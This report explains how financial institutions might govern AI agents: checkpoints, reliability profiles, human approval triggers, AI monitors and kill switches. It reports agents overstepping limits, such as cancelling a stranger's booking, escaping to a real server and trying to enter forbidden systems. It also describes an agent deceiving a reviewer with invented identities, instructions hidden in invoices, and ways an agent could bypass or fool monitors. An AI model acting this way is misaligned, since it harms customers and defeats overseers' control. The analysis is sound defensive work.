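A checkpoint can enforce only the rules it has. *The API was built for applications*, an opinion column in SC Media, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. It could not undo the cancellation.

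A bank's systems could have a gap similar to the gym's. A checkpoint would have stopped the gym cancellation if its rules had covered other people's bookings, or if it had refused every action that the rules did not expressly permit. Refusing by default is safer because the institution does not have to imagine every harmful act in advance, but the agent will also stop at any legitimate task that nobody listed. An overly broad permission, such as "The agent may cancel reservations", would still have allowed the cancellation at the gym.

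SAFR's attention to unusual actions could help here, since an engine might escalate an action the agent had never taken before, even if no rule forbade it. The institution would need a record of the agent's normal behavior, which does not yet exist for a new agent. It must also control who can edit the rulebook. At Citigroup, traders repeatedly changed a size limit without the required approval.

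### Harm spread over permitted steps

Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* argues that filters can miss harm when they check one step at a time. Suppose an agent receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. It updates the supplier's bank details, matches an invoice to an order and pays $45,000. The rules permit each step, but together the steps send the money to whoever wrote the email.

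The company can write some rules that take earlier steps into account. For example, the engine could enforce a daily limit or pause any payment to an account whose details changed in the past ten days. But such rules cover only the combinations of steps that somebody thought of. They also miss harms that appear only across many cases, such as a gap in a lender's approval rates between ethnic groups.

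Testing whole sequences before launch could find more of the dangerous combinations. *From Tasks to Teams* tests six popular models this way on finance management, online shopping and automated transactions. It reports that its method detected unsafe sequences with few false alarms.

### Wrong data and false explanations

If a supplier's invoice is for $4,500 and the agent reads it as $45,000, the payment is still within both limits and goes to a known account. The checkpoint will approve it unless a rule compares the amount with something the agent did not produce, such as the original purchase order. A similar comparison could have caught Citibank's Revlon error.

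A rule can also fail because its data is missing, as happened in 2022 with the warning about the total value of Citigroup's basket. If an engine cannot complete a check, it should treat the check as failed and pause the action.

The envelope itself may be false, and Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges this risk. A sophisticated attack, such as instructions hidden in an invoice, could make an agent submit a fabricated but consistent trace, for example one that falsely shows it verified the supplier's account. A gateway's own record of the agent's requests would show whether the agent called the verification tool. An institution that uses native integration therefore has good reason to keep such a record as well, even though Treblle profits from this advice.

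A false explanation could also mislead the person who receives an escalated action. SC Media reports that in 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, which caused no real harm, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. A bank could guard against such deception by showing reviewers the payee and amount from its own systems instead of relying on the agent's summary.

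### Delay and half-finished actions

Escalating an action adds to reviewers' workload and delays the action until a person decides. Circumstances may change during the delay. If someone approves the fifth payment two hours later, the company may have cancelled the order or another employee may have paid the invoice. The engine should therefore repeat its checks just before the payment runs, and an approval should expire if nobody uses it in time.

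Pausing an action can also do harm. Suppose a trading agent plans to buy $5 million of one bank's shares and sell $5 million of another's, so that a general fall in bank shares would cost the firm little. The engine lets the purchase through at 10:00 but holds the sale for 40 minutes. If bank shares fall 1% in that time, the firm loses $50,000 on the shares it bought, with no offsetting gain from the sale. Citigroup suffered a similar loss in 2018 when only one side of a client's trade went through. The engine would do better to evaluate the two orders as a single action and hold both or neither.

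The institution must also decide what its agents do when the checkpoint is out of order. Supplier payments can usually wait until it works again. But stopping an agent that blocks stolen cards would let thieves go on spending, so the bank might allow it to keep blocking cards under a simple set of emergency rules.

### Actions outside the checkpoint

A gateway can intercept only the requests that pass through it. An agent might also be able to log in to an old payment screen with an employee's password, which would bypass the gateway. Hsu and colleagues point out that published designs for controlling agents assume that the institution has listed the agent's tools in advance, that every use of a tool passes through the control system, and that the agent cannot gain new tools while it runs. Institutions with a mix of old systems may find it hard even to list the tools.

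An agent could bypass the checkpoint by using a forgotten interface that nobody had connected to it. Boksic reports that 17% of the software interfaces Treblle tracked were live but received no legitimate traffic, though this figure comes from a vendor's own data and is not specific to banks. Hsu and colleagues write that even the teams that deploy agents do not always know how far those agents can reach. They cite a July 2026 CNN report about an OpenAI test model that escaped and broke into a real company's server.

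The best defence is to make the checkpoint the agent's only way to act. If only the checkpoint holds the credentials for the payment system, an agent that avoids the checkpoint cannot pay anyone. The payment system should also enforce the limits itself, so that it rejects an over-limit payment of $60,000 even if the checkpoint mistakenly approves it.

### Stating and testing an agent's limits before launch

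A checkpoint decides whether one action may proceed. A board or supervisor wants to know, before an agent goes live, whether the limits on it work at all. Hsu and colleagues propose an *Agent Reliability Profile* for this purpose in their working draft of September 2026. The profile is a document in which an institution claims that an agent works reliably within stated bounds and gives evidence for the claim.

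The bounds have four parts. The *autonomy tier*, from T0 to T4, describes how much the agent does without a person and who takes over when it cannot continue. The *operational design domain* is the setting the institution has approved, including the task, the data, the customers and the country. The third part lists the types of action the agent may and may not take. The fourth is the *control envelope*, which describes the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps and approval gates. It is separate from SAFR's governance envelope, which describes a single action.

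The agent with the $50,000 limit would be in tier T3, because it handles the whole task but asks for help when a defined trigger occurs. Its domain might be invoices from the company's suppliers in one country. It could read invoices and make payments, but could not add suppliers, change its own limits or create other agents. Its control envelope would include the two limits, the rule on new payees and the checkpoint.

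The evidence for a Profile comes at three levels. At Level 1 the institution compiles its documents and settings without running the agent. This can already expose a contradiction, such as a policy that allows an agent only to read data when its password also lets it make changes. At Level 2 the institution tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each of the four parts has its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline:

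headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an outsider has tested the agent's actions and controls (Level 3), the company has done its own testing of the domain (Level 2), and only a written policy supports the autonomy tier (Level 1), the headline is Level 1, the lowest of the three. The company cannot use good evidence about spending limits to hide that nobody has tested whether the agent asks for help when it should.

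The company could use the hypothetical payments as tests. It might have the agent propose six payments in the same second and others on either side of midnight, and it might hide instructions in an invoice. Some requirements would be *floors*, which the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. If one floor is that the agent never tries to add a supplier, a single attempt blocks the Profile, even if the agent handled the other 999 invoices perfectly.

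A Profile also expires. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, it lasts a month, or less if the model, the tools or the controls change materially. In another example, a bank uses an agent to handle problem payments. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. Retesting would give a manager better grounds for confidence than the supplier's letter that TSB's chief information officer relied on.

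Testing every agent in this way could be impractical at a bank such as BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents. Hsu and colleagues would therefore give the shared platform its own Profile, which limits what any agent built there can do. Each agent's Profile would then rely on the platform's. This saves work, but one flaw in the platform's controls would invalidate the Profiles of all its agents.

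Hsu and colleagues describe the Profile and runtime controls such as SAFR as two halves of one mechanism. They seem right that nothing enforces a Profile's limits without runtime controls. But a supervisor could inspect the limits in a bank's runtime controls by asking to see its controls repository and audit log, so their claim that no outside party can do this without a Profile goes too far. The Profile's more distinctive contribution is a test in which someone deliberately tries to break the limits before real money is at stake. This test would not show whether a lender's agent treats groups of applicants equally, because Hsu and colleagues leave fairness to other frameworks.

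The Profile is even less tested than SAFR. The draft reports no results from real agents and leaves open how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent. An institution that can afford only one of the two for an agent that moves money should probably build the checkpoint, because only the checkpoint can stop a payment. It could still compile a Level 1 Profile, which Hsu and colleagues expect to be inexpensive. If the institution cannot, when asked, list the tools its agent can use, they recommend close scrutiny of that agent, whatever tier the institution claims for it.

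## When a person must approve or stop an agent: the Financial Stability Board's guidance

A checkpoint such as SAFR can pause a payment for a person to decide, but an institution must first choose which payments a person should review. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, advises on this choice in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final report on 15 October.

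The FSB cannot issue binding rules. Its draft calls the 12 practices a "menu" and lets smaller institutions apply only the relevant ones. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) confirms that the final practices are also voluntary. The tenth practice is to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. According to the draft, oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

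Many institutions already face this choice. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, although more than half of those users were only piloting them.

### Six forms of oversight

The draft lists six common forms of human oversight.

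| Form | What people do | Example or use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Set the system's autonomy and limits, and manage its overall impact | Highly autonomous AI, such as agents |
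| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Appeal against an output and seek redress | A customer appealing a refused loan |

An institution would normally combine several of these six forms. For example, a bank might use an agent to settle disputes over card purchases. An executive decides that the agent may refund up to $500 by itself, specialists handle the cases that are difficult for it, and customers can appeal. Human-in-the-loop is the only form that guarantees that a person sees each decision before it takes effect.

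The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance suggests using human-in-the-loop review where accuracy matters more than speed. For agents, reversibility matters too, so it is more important for a person to review a wire transfer, which is harder to reverse, than an internal case note.

The draft also recommends setting triggers for changing the form of oversight while the agent is running, based on the agent's performance or on users' requests. For instance, if reviewers usually override 1% of the dispute agent's proposals and the figure rises to 4%, the bank could require approval for every refund until it finds out why.

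### Controls on agents that move money

For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft suggests requiring approval from one person, or from two (*dual authorisation*), for transactions above a certain value.

A second approver helps less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments. If their errors are unrelated, only 16% of wrong payments get past both. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, 40% still get through. All three people who handled Citibank's Revlon payment, for example, misunderstood the same boxes. The two approvers should check different things. One could compare the invoice with the order, and the other could confirm the account by phoning the supplier on a number the bank already had.

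The draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transaction. If a bank applied this to every payment, staff would have to release even a $12 refund prepared by an agent. A busy bank would probably release payments in batches. In a batch of 300 payments totaling $2 million, one fraudulent payment of $45,000 changes the total by about 2%, which nobody is likely to notice. The release screen would need to show new recipients and unusual amounts separately.

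The draft also suggests keeping an audit trail of the agent's transactions. Elsewhere it proposes recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and how it interpreted success. The record of how the agent interpreted success could reveal a mistake that the transactions alone would not. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue invoices might count an invoice as dealt with after marking it as a duplicate.

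The draft would also have institutions prohibit certain actions outright, require approval for steps outside the agent's original task, and limit its contact with other systems until they are confident that such contact is safe. DIGIT describes one of the report's case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. At that stage, the insurer could still remove the agents' access.

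### From a value limit to a risk-based trigger

In its final report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asks more of firms on approval than it did in the draft. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, attributes the changes to comments on the draft, institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents carry.

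The draft had already mentioned approval for high-risk actions, but its example for payments was a limit on value. A payment's value can be a poor guide to its risk.

| | Regular supplier, batch transfer | New recipient, instant payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $60,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance that the payment is wrong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Share the bank would not recover | 10% | 90% |
| Expected loss | $0.60 | $36 |

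If a review takes six minutes and the reviewer costs $40 an hour, each review costs $4. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save the bank an average of $0.36 on the first payment and $21.60 on the second. A trigger set at $50,000 would send only the first payment to the reviewer.

A bank should still keep an upper limit on value because expected losses are averages. A single mistaken payment of $50 million could do a small bank lasting damage, even if such mistakes are extremely rare.

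The calculation also requires error rates, which a bank does not have for a new agent. The bank could begin with triggers that catch many actions, then relax those that rarely catch a mistake. It would also need to check a random sample of the actions that set off no trigger, to learn which mistakes the triggers miss.

Some triggers rely on the agent itself. The draft notes that institutions may design a system to ask for human feedback in specific situations or to report how confident it is. This helps when the agent detects an unreadable document, but much less when it has misinterpreted its task, because it may then report high confidence in a wrong answer. Triggers for the most harmful actions should therefore depend on facts that other software can check, such as the age of the recipient's account record.

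Rules for when a person must step in can become outdated. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". Suppose a bank lets an agent pay regular suppliers without approval, then gives it permission to edit supplier records. The agent can now redirect a regular supplier's money, so exempting these payments from approval is no longer safe.

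### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The draft suggested that institutions adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" as they use more of them. The FSB removed this from the final report. In its place, CNA reports, the FSB says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

Comparing agents to staff has some practical value. A bank gives a new payments clerk a manager, an individual login and a spending limit. It watches her work closely at first, does not let her both create a supplier and pay it, and cancels her access when she leaves. Each of these controls would also be sensible for an agent. The draft separately recommends giving agents individual identifiers and only the permissions they need. A bank that thinks of its agents as staff may also be less likely to forget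 to cancel an old agent's access.

A manager who has watched a clerk work well for six months can reasonably expect her to work much the same way next month, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. If a bank runs 1,000 copies of an agent, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas 1,000 clerks would make different mistakes. A clerk also has reasons to be careful that an agent lacks, because she could lose her job or go to prison.

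OpenAI, which sells agents to businesses, warns in its guidance on agent security that an agent might continue where a person or an ordinary program would stop. It says that conventional software usually follows a path its developers set in advance, while an agent chooses its own actions and works just as fast. A clerk who finds that the system will let her pay herself probably knows she should not, but for an agent, the bank has to write that limit down and enforce it.

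The FSB was probably right to drop the phrase, because it could encourage managers to trust an agent just because it has behaved well in the past. It could also confuse who is accountable. A bank may discipline a clerk who breaks its rules, but only people and institutions can answer for an agent that does. Banks can keep the logins, spending limits and separation of duties without comparing agents to employees.

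### How many reviewers the triggers require

Every trigger adds to reviewers' work. Suppose a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each review takes six minutes. If the triggers send 2% of actions to a person, reviewers receive 400 cases, which take 40 hours, or a full day's work for five people on eight-hour shifts. If the triggers send 10%, reviewers receive 2,000 cases, which take 200 hours and require 25 people.

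Whether the 20 extra reviewers are worthwhile depends on the errors they find. Suppose 20 of the day's actions are wrong. The narrower triggers, aimed at the riskiest actions, cover 12 of these errors, and the wider ones cover 16. At $320 per reviewer per day, the bank would pay $1,600 for each of the four additional errors, even if the reviewers miss nothing. That is worth paying to stop an irrecoverable payment of $45,000, but not to correct a wrong reference number.

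The wider triggers may also make reviewers less attentive. About one case in 33 contains an error under the narrower triggers, compared with one in 125 under the wider ones, so a reviewer who handles 80 cases a day would often go a full day without seeing a mistake.

Five reviewers, who together can finish 50 cases an hour, are also too few if the cases arrive unevenly. If 120 arrive between nine and ten in the morning, 70 are still waiting at ten, and a payment that joins the queue then will wait about 84 minutes. The bank could hire more people for the morning or, if it has designed the process well, move the irreversible and urgent cases to the front.

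A bank can reduce interruptions by asking for approval of a whole task. Anthropic observes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests when a task needs dozens of actions. Its coding tool, Claude Code, therefore lets the user review a plan instead of each action. A payments agent could similarly present a list of 40 suppliers, accounts and amounts for one approval. The person would need time to read the list, and software would have to stop the agent if it departed from any item.

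### Telling careful approval from routine approval

The draft recommends analysing reviewers' decisions to check that oversight is working. It suggests investigating when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls "rubber-stamping". It also suggests investigating overrides that suggest the agent is pervasively misaligned, meaning it often pursues something other than what the institution wants.

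A reviewer may approve a long run of cases because the agent got them all right, and the agent's error rate helps to show how likely that is. Suppose a reviewer has approved 400 cases in a row. If one escalated case in 50 is wrong, the chance that all 400 were correct is about 0.03%, so she has almost certainly missed some errors. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 67%, and her record is very weak evidence of how carefully she works.

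The bank could learn more by planting errors. It might mix 20 wrong payments into the reviewer's queue over a month, after making sure the payment system would reject any she approved. If she stops only six, she is probably missing most of the real errors too. Averaging eight seconds on cases that need six minutes also suggests she isn't checking them properly, whatever she decides.

A reviewer who overrides 40% of proposals may be too suspicious, or may be the only one who has noticed a fault in the agent. Giving the same cases to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's decisions would help the bank tell which.

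Institutions also influence how carefully people review, and the draft advises them to reward the quality of oversight decisions. A bank that praises staff for clearing the queue by the end of the day gives them a reason to approve the agent's decisions, because an override usually takes longer to explain. However, the study of a Chinese lender's loan officers suggested that better incentives cannot fully replace a lighter workload.

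The draft would also have institutions use reviewers' overrides to improve the AI system, which could make the system worse if the reviews are poor. For example, if a tired reviewer approves 30 wrong payments and the bank treats her approvals as examples of correct decisions, the agent may become more likely to repeat the errors.

### How prescriptive the guidance should be

The FSB's draft suggests human approval "at appropriate checkpoints" but lets each institution decide how many checkpoints an agent needs and where to place them. Guidance could set a fixed number, but the FSB writes that it does not intend to impose a prescriptive approach. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), an industry body, welcomed the consultation in July. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American, German and Spanish banking associations among the other respondents.

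Checks at several points can catch different errors. A person who reviews a loan agent's data may notice a missing bank statement that someone who sees only the final refusal might miss. But if each of the 400 escalated cases in the illustration needed three separate six-minute reviews, the bank would need 15 reviewers instead of five.

There is also a good argument against a single numerical rule, since a $10,000 approval limit might suit an agent that pays a small firm's bills but be far too low for one that moves securities between large banks. But a bank that sets its own triggers can set them so high that they almost never operate, and still claim to have human oversight.

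Supervisors could let each bank set its own triggers for human review but ask for evidence that they work. A bank could report what share of its agents' actions went to a person, how often reviewers changed the outcome, and how many errors it found in a random sample of the actions no person reviewed. A bank that escalates 0.1% of actions may have a good agent if the sample contains few errors, but many errors would mean it has set its triggers badly.

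The UK's FCA has kept its principles-based approach but added examples. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA, in guidance announced on 19 October, expects firms to have escalation triggers, human oversight and personally accountable senior managers. The FCA found that some firms had added governance only after deploying AI, or had not adapted their monitoring when their systems changed. It also plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

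### Using AI to monitor AI

A bank that cannot afford 25 reviewers may use another AI system to decide what its staff should see. In its draft, the FSB expects that AI-in-the-loop may become necessary as institutions use AI in more places, and accepts that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or "performed by AI". Institutions and individuals remain accountable even when AI does most of the monitoring.

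Suppose an AI monitor examines all 20,000 actions, including the 20 wrong ones. It catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. People would review about 218 cases, including 18 real errors. Three reviewers could handle these, compared with five under the narrower triggers, and more of the errors would reach a person.

That result assumes the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of error. Suppose half of the 20 errors come from a weakness the two systems share, such as misreading the same type of invoice, and the monitor misses all of those. It still catches 90% of the other ten, so 11 errors get through rather than two. The bank might not notice the difference, because the monitor would still be finding errors every day.

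An attacker could also exploit a weakness shared by the agent and the monitor. Instructions hidden in an invoice might cause the agent to pay it and the monitor to approve the payment. The draft's advice on cyber security warns that advanced AI can sometimes compromise a layer of defence such as detection, and recommends several layers so that the others still work if one fails.

Using a model from a different AI provider may reduce the overlap, but two models can still misread the same ambiguous document. Giving the monitor different evidence, such as the original order and the supplier's past invoices, would help more. Fixed rules should continue to enforce the most important limits, since text in an invoice cannot override a spending cap.

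People would also need to test the monitor separately from the agent by giving it known errors, including some the agent has made before. If the agent and the monitor agree on nearly everything, that alone does not show that either is right.

### Who stops the agent, and what takes over

A reviewer can refuse one payment, but the bank needs its kill switch to stop an agent that is making thousands of bad decisions. In the draft, the term covers both a complete shutdown and "graduated degradation", in which work passes in stages from the agent to people.

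A bank may have a working switch to stop an agent, but its staff may not know who should use it. If the employee watching the agent at 2 a.m. has to wake an executive for permission, the agent keeps working until the executive answers. Suppose a faulty payments agent costs the bank $36,000 a minute after recoveries, and getting permission takes ten minutes. Waiting costs $360,000 if the fault is real, while an unnecessary stop costs $20,000 in delays and overtime. Stopping at once is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above about 5.3%. The bank should therefore let the person on duty stop the agent on a reasonable suspicion, and should not punish her for a false alarm.

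Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it, because the people who depend on it will want it back quickly. The bank could require two people to agree, one of whom did not build the agent or benefit from its output. The draft similarly supports assigning monitoring to staff who took no part in development, because they are likely to be more objective.

Staff also need to know which signals call for action. Some are clear enough for software to stop the agent without waiting for a person. If an agent normally sends $2 million an hour, software might alert a person at $3 million and pause the agent at $4 million. Other signals need judgement, such as a run of similar complaints or an agent that starts reading customer records unrelated to its task. The draft recommends watching for this kind of unusual access.

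A kill switch must cut off the agent's ability to act, because an instruction to stop may not be enough. CNA reports that incidents such as the OpenAI agent's escape in July have made policymakers more worried about AI getting around safeguards. A bank can cancel the agent's credentials at the payment system, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. The bank also has to stop any other agents that the first one started and any payments that the first one scheduled.

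If the bank switches the agent off and people take over all 20,000 daily actions at six minutes each, it would need 250 people, so it has to decide in advance which tasks come first. Staff might keep blocking stolen cards and paying salaries while marketing letters wait. Alternatively, the bank could restrict the agent without switching it off. For example, the agent could keep preparing payments for people to release, as long as the fault does not affect what it prepares. The FCA also expects firms to maintain fallback options and to understand how far they rely on a single model.

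A bank can rehearse stopping an agent by creating a harmless fault at an inconvenient time, such as a Friday evening, without telling the staff on duty. It should record when someone noticed the fault, when they decided to act and when the last payment stopped. Staff should then run the fallback for several hours and account for every half-finished task, since a drill that ends when the agent stops would miss the most laborious part. The FCA wants firms' incident reporting to include significant AI failures and near-misses, so the drill could also test whether staff know what to report and to whom.

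The draft describes a scenario from the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between UK authorities and financial firms that added cases involving AI to its library of possible disasters in 2026. A criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts for large-scale theft and fraud. This would make a harder test because switching off the firm's own agents would leave those accounts open. If one of the accounts had the right permissions, the criminal could use it to switch the agents back on.
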